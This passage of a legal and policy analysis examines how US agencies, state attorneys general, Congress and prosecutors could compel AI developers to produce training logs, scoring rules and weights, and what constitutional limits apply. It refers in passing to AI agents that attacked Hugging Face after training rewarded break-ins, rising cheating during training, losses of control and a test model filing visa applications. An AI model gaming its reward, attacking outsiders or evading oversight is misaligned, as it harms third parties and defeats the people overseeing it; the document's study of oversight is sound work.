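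SB 53 helps the attorney general show that such records are relevant. A large developer breaks the Act if it fails to follow its own framework, in which it must explain how it manages the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. If a developer promises in its framework to investigate any training run in which cheating rises sharply, the attorney general could subpoena the logs and scoring rules from such a run, because they would show whether the company kept its promise. The attorney general could do this even if the incident never met the definition of a critical safety incident.

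The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company blamed its agents' actions on a badly worded prompt, officials would need the training records to show that it knew this explanation was false.

Employees can tell officials which records to seek. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or legal violations to the attorney general, if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training environments might not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation. If an employee identified a particular training run, the attorney general could write a much more precise subpoena.

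Other states have comparable general powers. New York's attorney general can subpoena records in fraud and consumer-protection investigations. When investigating suspected consumer fraud, the Illinois attorney general can examine records and "merchandise", which state law defines to include intangible goods and services. That definition is a plausible basis for asking to test a chatbot on sale, but not a research model the company never sold. SB 315 does not say that a breach of its rules counts as consumer fraud, so the attorney general would first need to find a misleading statement or unfair practice.

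Attorneys general have begun to use these powers on AI companies. Texas sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over chatbots it said posed as mental-health tools. California opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026 over sexual images made with Grok.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may yield more evidence than its subpoenas, which the state says produced little that was not already public. Once a case is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other, and both California and federal court rules let a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronically stored information. The right to test matters because an investigator needs to test weights and checkpoints. OpenAI could object that such testing is irrelevant or too burdensome, and a judge could restrict it to OpenAI's own machines. The attorney general would also have to seek such testing,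 and a case about false assurances gives him as little reason to study training as it would give the FTC.

### Texas's list

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, lists what the attorney general may request after receiving a complaint through an official website. The list includes high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and how the company monitors it after release. He can also request the metrics the company uses to judge performance, the system's known limitations and a description of "the type of data" used to train it.

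These items would help someone decide whether to investigate, but a description of the type of data could be as short as "public web pages, licensed books and human feedback". The last item on the list is broader and lets the attorney general request other relevant documentation that is reasonably necessary for the investigation. The attorney general could argue that this covers logs, training records and perhaps scoring rules. A company would answer that the legislature had just asked for high-level descriptions, so it is unlikely to have meant the last item to include the raw material behind them. A file of weights is hard to describe as "documentation" on any reading.

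Texas's law, unlike SB 53, applies to developers of any size, but its main prohibitions on private companies cover only intentional conduct, such as developing a system in order to encourage self-harm or crime. Training records might prove that a company deliberately rewarded harmful behaviour. If they showed that a badly written scoring rule had rewarded it by accident, as OpenAI's account of its training suggests, the company would probably not have broken these prohibitions. The attorney general can also bring ordinary consumer-protection cases, where his power to demand documents does not depend on the list.

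### Reports as a trigger, and as a substitute

Supporters of reporting laws see them as a first step. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation. Developers had previously given officials little information. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a lead author of the policy report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group studied regularly reported incidents.

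The existence of an incident report may be more useful to an investigator than its contents. Officials learn that something happened and when, and the company commits to an account early, before anyone knows which version of events will suit it best. If the logs later contradict that account, investigators can use the discrepancy as evidence.

The opposing argument is that the company under scrutiny writes the summary and has an incentive to describe the event narrowly. An official who has only the summary may see no reason to ask for more, so a brief, accurate report that omits the training history could prevent a warranted inquiry. The incident definitions make this worse, because most of them require someone to be hurt. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of the losses of control that California says the company acknowledged to investigators.

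The evidence so far favors the critics' view of what the reports contain, but supporters have a good case that officials are better off with the reports than without them. New York's office could improve the reports without new legislation by requiring each one to include an inventory of the model's checkpoints, training runs, environments and logs, with the name, date and location of each. An inventory reveals few trade secrets, takes a developer little time to prepare, and would let an attorney general name the records in a subpoena.

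## Federal reporting of training runs, and proposals for wider access

From October 2023 to January 2025, federal policy called for developers of the largest AI models to report on their training runs during training. None of the three states requires this. President Biden created the duty in Executive Order 14110, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Nothing equivalent has replaced it. Federal officials now tell developers to report incidents but have not publicly named a law that makes this compulsory.

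### What the order asked for

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can impose duties on a private company only if a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of American industry for national defence. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general models that could threaten security. Each company had to report on:

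1. Its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the third item included any tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself.

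The reporting duty covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity. A cluster counted if its machines shared one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but real training runs are slower, so the job would take several weeks. Officials would therefore have known from the cluster reports where a reportable run could happen before anyone started one.

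The order called for descriptions of all this, including who held the weights, but not for the weights themselves or the training data. Its demand for "records" about training activity might have covered the logs of a run, though nobody is known to have argued this. Red-team results could show what a developer knew about its model's abilities, but not which training tasks had produced those abilities.

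The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had started using the Act to compel these reports. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to tell the bureau every quarter about any reportable training run or cluster they planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It never issued a final version, and Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

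### What section 705 lets the government inspect

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act but used only part of the power it gives. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information, require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a person's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Since 2003 it has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department uses it to survey ordinary industries. In November 2026, Commerce and the Defense Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, which Newsroom America files under the Defense Production Act.

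The word "property" in Section 705 would help an investigator who wanted weights. The FTC has to argue that a file of weights is a document, but a developer could hardly deny that its weights are its property. Training data and logs count as records, much as they do for the FTC. Section 705 also lets the president require "the keeping of such records", so the government could arguably order a developer to save checkpoints from its next training run.

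The main limit is the inquiry's purpose, because the information must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act. Officials must first define the inquiry's scope and establish that no other agency already has adequate data. A study of whether AI models are reliable enough for military use would easily qualify. An inquiry into why one company's agents attacked another company is harder to justify, although the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. The government would have a stronger argument after an attack on a power grid than it had after the attack on Hugging Face.

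If a company defies a subpoena under section 705, the government must ask a federal district court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might concern an executive who refuses to comply. The section also protects confidential information from publication, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

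### Whether a president could revive the duty

A president could reissue the order quickly if the Act was still in force. The Act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it, judging by the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Later extensions have been short. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of a stopgap funding bill, moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension very probably survived into the final law, in which case the Act was still in force in early December but was due to expire within days.

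It is unclear whether the powers in section 705 would continue after that. Under the section's own terms, they last while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Act's expiry clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *War and National Defense*, lists the few provisions that survive, and section 705 is not among them. A developer would certainly raise this conflict, and a court might resolve it by letting officials investigate conduct from before the expiry date but barring new surveys.

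The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the Act for longer, to September 2031. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Critics of Biden's order argued that section 705 exists to find out what industry can produce for the country's defence, and that Biden had instead used it for continuing regulation of companies that might never sell to the military. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that the order used a Cold War law to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI.

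The objection to the reports is weaker than it first appears, because Section 705 expressly allows the president to require reports and does not limit how often, and the order did not forbid any company from training or releasing a model. The objection would be much stronger against a demand for weights and scoring rules after an accident, because the government would then be investigating a company's conduct, and a court would want a convincing link to national defence.

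The Trump administration has itself threatened to use the Act against an AI developer. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the department threatened to compel it under the Act or label it a military supply chain risk. Anthropic still refused, so the department applied the label and Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked those measures later that month.

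The department never invoked the Act, so the lawsuit did not test it. The threat also rested on a different part of the law, which lets the government require a supplier to fill its orders before those of other customers. The government could use that part to force a company to supply a product, but it is a poor basis for obtaining records. The House bill would restrict its use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Even so, the episode shows that this administration does not regard AI developers as beyond the Act's reach.

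### What the administration asks for now

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. The signed version asks for 30 and keeps a classified review of the models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as voluntary and says it stops short of licensing.

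The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), described it as a commitment to self-police. Press accounts of the accord do not mention any right for officials to see the material that a company's hired auditor may see.

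On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is another of its leaders. Within 120 days, by February 2027, it is to recommend a federal role in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better, partly by using its existing powers, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

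Five days later the Force told AI companies to report security incidents and repair the damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the statement followed Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force as saying, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News), which relays Anadolu Agency's account of the Axios story, says the Force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step.

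Published accounts of the statement do not identify a statute behind it, a way of checking compliance or a penalty for refusal. A presidential task force cannot impose duties on companies on its own authority. Clayton's later remarks also suggest that the duty did not yet exist in law. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that on 17 October he cited the visa incident as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force had by then set up a committee on reporting and response.

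A developer that ignored the call would therefore probably break no law, but it would still take a risk. Ferguson's agency can issue compulsory demands and had already sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Defense Department, whose technology chief also helps lead the Force, had shown in February how it could punish a supplier without using the Defense Production Act. These pressures may be enough to make developers report incidents promptly, but they are less likely to make them hand over training records, because nobody has defined what a report must contain.

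### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced this bill in September 2025. It would come closer than any federal power now in force to giving officials what an inquiry into training needs. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law, for models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include:

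- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the software that puts the model into operation
- detailed information about its training and architecture

Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

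Naming weights and training data would end most of the arguments about definitions in the FTC's powers and the EU AI Act. The bill's purposes would also help. Its programme would assess the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and an official could reasonably say that this assessment requires knowing what training had rewarded.

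The bill does not name checkpoints or reinforcement-learning environments, though "code" and "detailed information" about training might cover the environments. It also would not require developers to keep old records. It is unclear whether the bill would cover unreleased models. Its ban applies only to deployment outside the developer's custody, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from testing its research model. The duty to supply material is separate from the ban, but it applies to developers of systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and OpenAI could argue that a model it never meant to release was not for such use.

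Opponents can fairly call the bill a licensing scheme, because a developer in a dispute with the department over a request could not release its model. They can also object that if several companies sent their weights to one department, a single breach could expose them all. Supporters can answer that the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to guarding secrets, but the bill would be safer if it required officials to test models on the developer's machines whenever possible. The fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also crude. It will miss some dangerous models as developers learn to train more efficiently, and cover more ordinary ones as computing gets cheaper.

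The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and no vote on it has been reported. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Bills that could displace the states' laws

Other federal proposals might leave investigators with weaker powers than they have now. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can lead to lawsuits, but it cannot invalidate a state law by itself.

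In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described it as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Another critic, Nathan Calvin, objected that it seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to stop a company from developing or deploying a model.

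If such a bill replaced only the states' AI laws, attorneys general would lose the incident reports and the Illinois audits but keep their general subpoena powers, which cover far more material. Those powers would be harder to use, because attorneys general could no longer cite a breach of SB 53 to justify a demand for training logs. A federal reporting duty would make up for this only if a federal agency could also demand the records behind the reports.

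### Congressional subpoenas

A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony without any statute on AI. It must be pursuing a legitimate legislative purpose, which is easy to show while Congress is considering AI bills. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, as Axios reported. Such inquiries usually start with a letter, which a company may legally ignore. Nobody has publicly reported a subpoena in Hawley's inquiry.

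If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can ask the Justice Department to prosecute it for contempt of Congress, though the department may decline. The Senate can also ask the federal court in Washington to order compliance. Either course can take many months.

Congress is a bad place to send model weights. Committees do not have to accept commercial secrecy as a reason for refusal, and the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they disclose in official proceedings. Committees also lack the hardware to run a frontier model. A committee would do better to demand OpenAI's internal reviews and graphs of misconduct during training, then question under oath the engineers who produced them.

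Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and will take over the committees running these inquiries on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Hawley will then lose his power as a chairman. Blumenthal, who led the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations until January 2025 and has since been its senior Democrat, would be well placed to continue the inquiries.

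### Criminal investigations

A federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that works with prosecutors to investigate suspected crimes, can subpoena "books, papers, documents, data, or other objects". The word "data" makes it hard to argue that weights or training sets are not covered. A court will normally reject a relevance objection if there is a reasonable possibility that the material bears on the investigation. Agents can also copy or seize storage media with a search warrant, which requires probable cause.

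Prosecutors would have difficulty identifying a crime, because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have gained unauthorised access knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. They would have to show that somebody at the company had the necessary state of mind, which could make training records more important here than in a consumer-protection case. If engineers had seen that training rewarded break-ins and expected the agents to attack outsiders during the July test, the scoring rules and the engineers' messages about them would be central evidence.

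The Congressional Research Service explains that Trump ordered the Justice Department in June to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime. The Super Intelligence Force also has a committee on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Prosecutors have not announced a case against any developer over its agents' conduct, but grand juries work in secret, and one could already be investigating.

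Grand jury secrecy limits what anyone besides prosecutors could learn. Prosecutors generally need a court's permission to share grand jury material with a civil regulator such as the FTC, and they rarely publish their findings when they decline to bring charges. They might obtain every checkpoint and scoring rule, conclude that no employee intended a crime, and close the case without telling anyone why the model behaved as it did.

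## What the US Constitution allows a regulator to demand

Even if a statute clearly authorises a federal agency to demand model weights, the developer can argue that the demand violates the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Fifth protects people from having to incriminate themselves and requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The First protects speech. No court is known to have ruled on a demand for a frontier model's weights, so both sides would have to argue from cases about salt producers, junkyards, pesticides and encryption.

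Suppose Congress has passed a law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and a company's AI agents have shut down the pumps at a water utility. A federal agency orders the company to supply a copy of the model's weights, all its training data and its training code, and promises to keep everything confidential. A court would probably uphold much of this order. The demand for all the training data is the part most likely to fail, and the company has a good case for keeping the weights on its own machines.

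### Searches and subpoenas

The police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to search a company's private offices, but an agency can demand records in writing on much weaker grounds. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give the Labor Department records it wanted so it could find out whether federal wage law covered them and whether they were obeying it. The Supreme Court sided with the department, requiring only that the inquiry be lawful, the records relevant and the demand reasonably specific. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the FTC had told salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order on their pricing. The Court upheld the demand and said an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

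The weights and training code easily meet this standard, because both bear directly on why the agents attacked the pumps. A demand for the training data is harder to justify, since almost none of it concerns water utilities. The agency could reply that nobody knows in advance which text mattered. It could also cite *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that a demand is too burdensome only if it threatens to seriously disrupt the company's business. A judge would still probably tell the agency to start with the parts of the data most likely to explain the attack.

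Users might also object to a demand for training data that includes their chats. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's location history from a phone company, even though the records belong to the company. People tell chatbots things at least as private as where they have been. No court is known to have applied *Carpenter* to conversations in a training set.

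The company must also be able to challenge the order before it is penalized for refusing. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a warehouse owner who had refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. It also said that a company can ask a court to review an agency's subpoena before facing any penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show the police their guest registers, because the owners had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker first.

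FTC demands meet this requirement because the agency has to ask a court to enforce them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. A law that imposed such fines before a judge had considered the company's objections would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Congress could fix this by suspending the fines while a company challenges a demand in good faith.

The government can sometimes inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant or prior review. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a car-dismantling junkyard and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and held that such inspections require a substantial government interest, a real need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that lets owners know what to expect and limits inspectors' discretion.

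In *Patel* the Court said that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added others, and banking, with its long history of government examiners, is a natural comparison. Frontier AI probably doesn't qualify yet, because its developers need no federal licence and the first state reporting law took effect only in January 2026. The Court treated danger to the public as relevant in *Patel*, so the argument for including AI will get stronger if incidents get worse and Congress regulates the industry in detail. An agency doesn't need the exception if it drafts its order as a subpoena and allows time for a judge to review it.

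### Self-incrimination and trade secrets

An AI company could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, because the Supreme Court has held since 1906 that corporations do not have it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that the person who keeps a company's records cannot use a personal privilege to withhold them. Braswell, the president and sole shareholder of two companies, had to produce their books, although prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had done so. An AI company's chief scientist would have to produce the training code, but could still refuse to answer questions if the answers might be incriminating.

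The property claim is more serious. A trade secret is information that is valuable because a company has kept it secret from competitors, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary on California's training-data law. Unpublished weights and training code fit that description well.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto gave research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to get its pesticides approved, and a later law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use it when assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the EPA had taken that property depended on what the law said when Monsanto submitted the data:

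- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting it.
- From then until September 1978, the law let Monsanto mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Publishing that data, or using it to help a competitor, could be a taking.
- After that, the law told companies how the EPA might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell its product, could not complain of a taking.

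An agency that orders confidential disclosure is therefore in a strong legal position, because the secret keeps its value. That position would be much weaker if the agency used the copy for anything beyond the investigation. For example, if it used the model to defend government networks, it would be getting the company's product for free. Its position would be weaker still if it showed the training code to a competitor.

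*Monsanto* is less helpful to the government on the question of known terms, because Monsanto got a government approval in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where a programme made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government without proper payment. It rejected the comparison with *Monsanto* because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government hands out. An AI developer would say the same about selling a chatbot, even if Congress had announced in advance that any company training a frontier model must open its records after a serious incident. The government's argument would be stronger if companies accepted inspection in return for a licence or a federal contract.

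*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a reporting law can fail because the state may publish what it collects. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and could publish the lists if it thought this might reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston blocked the law because publication would destroy the value of the companies' recipes without compensation. The lead opinion also rejected the idea that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for that loss.

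Oregon later won a similar case about drug prices, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price rises to a state agency, which may publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims, and the state had published none of the information they covered. The court rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would automatically be a taking.

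PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. It argues that the ruling prevents manufacturers from ever bringing a takings claim because their industry is heavily regulated. Moreno's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (2026) reports that the Court asked the federal government for its opinion on 22 June 2026. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026), which uses the case's new name, lists the petition as pending. If the Supreme Court takes the case, its decision could affect how much a new AI law can reduce developers' expectations of secrecy.

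Even a good takings claim would rarely stop the order. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation, and in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue for payment afterwards. Compensation for frontier weights could run to billions of dollars. But a company might get nothing if hackers stole the weights from the agency, because courts generally do not treat a loss as a taking if the government neither intended it nor should have expected it. That risk gives a developer good reason to resist making a copy.

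### Whether code and weights are speech

Courts began to treat computer code as speech in disputes over encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the court ruled again, so *Bernstein* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code online, and another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

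The First Amendment's protection of code has limits. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Training code is therefore speech to some extent. Whether weights are speech is a harder question, which no court has decided. A developer could argue that weights embody thousands of choices about how a model should answer, and that researchers publish them to share their work. But the *Junger* court relied on people's ability to read source code, and nobody can read weights. The closest ruling is probably *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage of the case to treat a chatbot's output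 as protected speech.

Establishing that the demanded material is speech would help a developer less than it might expect. Emails and diaries are speech, and courts routinely enforce subpoenas for them. *Bernstein* is of little use to the company because the order doesn't stop it from publishing anything. The company might do better to claim that choosing training data is an editorial decision, like choosing what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its feed as expression. But in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), a retired army officer suing a television producer for libel wanted to ask how the programme had been edited, and the Court refused to create a privilege for editorial decisions.

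### Telling the public and telling an agency

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts apply one of three tests. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs a substantial interest and a law that fits that interest reasonably closely. Under the most lenient test, the requirement need only be reasonably related to a legitimate aim.

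Courts often apply their most lenient First Amendment test when a state requires factual statements in advertising. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would pay no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to add this because the information was factual, uncontroversial and about his own services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded abortions. The Court did not apply *Zauderer*, because the notice concerned someone else's services and a controversial subject, and it found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

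In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The attorney general would then publish the reports. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional because it made the companies take positions on contested political questions.

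The hypothetical order requires neither publication nor an opinion. Koh points out that medical device makers already report injuries to one federal agency and other companies report executives' pay to another. Two other appeals courts have upheld reporting duties because they did not force anyone to express a view. One case involved a tax form on cash payments, and the other involved an investment manager's reports on its holdings. Koh found "several compelling reasons" to adopt this approach, but the court upheld Oregon's law on the more traditional ground that the reports were commercial speech and the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

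Keeping compelled information confidential helps the government defend a demand, but doesn't guarantee that a court will uphold it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Although the state would have kept the assessments confidential, the court applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional, because companies had to give opinions about speech. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's practice of collecting the names of charities' major donors in confidence. The state had demanded names from every charity, although it seldom used them in fraud investigations. An agency that demands records from one developer after a serious incident can explain much better why it needs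 them.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most important pending case on AI disclosure is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Each summary must cover at least twelve topics, and the law makes no exception for trade secrets. The company, now called SpaceXAI, makes property and compelled-speech claims and also argues that the law is too vague to follow, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

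On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but thought xAI had described its own too abstractly, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). A developer that wants to resist a demand may therefore have to tell the judge, at least under seal, exactly what is secret and why it is valuable.

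xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

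xAI and California disagree mainly about which constitutional test applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, California wants the test that is easiest for the law to pass, and Judge Bernal used intermediate scrutiny. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

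The climate ruling shows which disclosures the Ninth Circuit currently lets a state require. On 9 November the court let California make large companies publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. But it found that the state probably could not require reports on the climate risks a company faces, because those call for predictions and subjective judgements (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). The state was also likely to lose on requiring companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers.

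By that reasoning, a demand for raw records may be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than a demand for the developer's views about them. A file of scores from a training run is factual, while a published assessment of whether a model might escape human control looks more like a climate-risk report. Developers could use this argument against parts of SB 53, although predicting what their own product will do is closer to ordinary safety reporting than predicting the effects of climate change is.

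The outcome of xAI's case will matter less to the hypothetical order. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose source code or weights, as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) note in defending the law in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* A win for California would therefore not establish that an agency can demand either. If xAI won on trade secrets alone, the agency could answer that it was not publishing anything.

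### Demands that punish or deter speech

An agency with the legal power to demand information can still violate the First Amendment by using that power to punish a critic. In November 2023 Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that X had shown companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a 16-page demand for twenty categories of information, including "all data sets and code" needed to reproduce its studies of online advertising. The FTC did not say in the demand what law Media Matters might have broken.

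In August 2025 a district judge blocked a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demand to Media Matters as probable retaliation. Two months later the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend that ruling. Under the appeals court's decision, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the agency did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the agency to act. The recipient of an FTC demand normally has to wait until the agency asks a court to enforce it before challenging it. Media Matters could sue earlier because the demand had already led its reporters to avoid some subjects and other groups to stop working with it. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual and the ruling preliminary.

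The courts never gave a final ruling on the FTC's demand to Media Matters. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, and Media Matters dropped its lawsuit on 4 May after the agency agreed never to send it a substantially similar one, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025, since updated). The agency also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate news sites.

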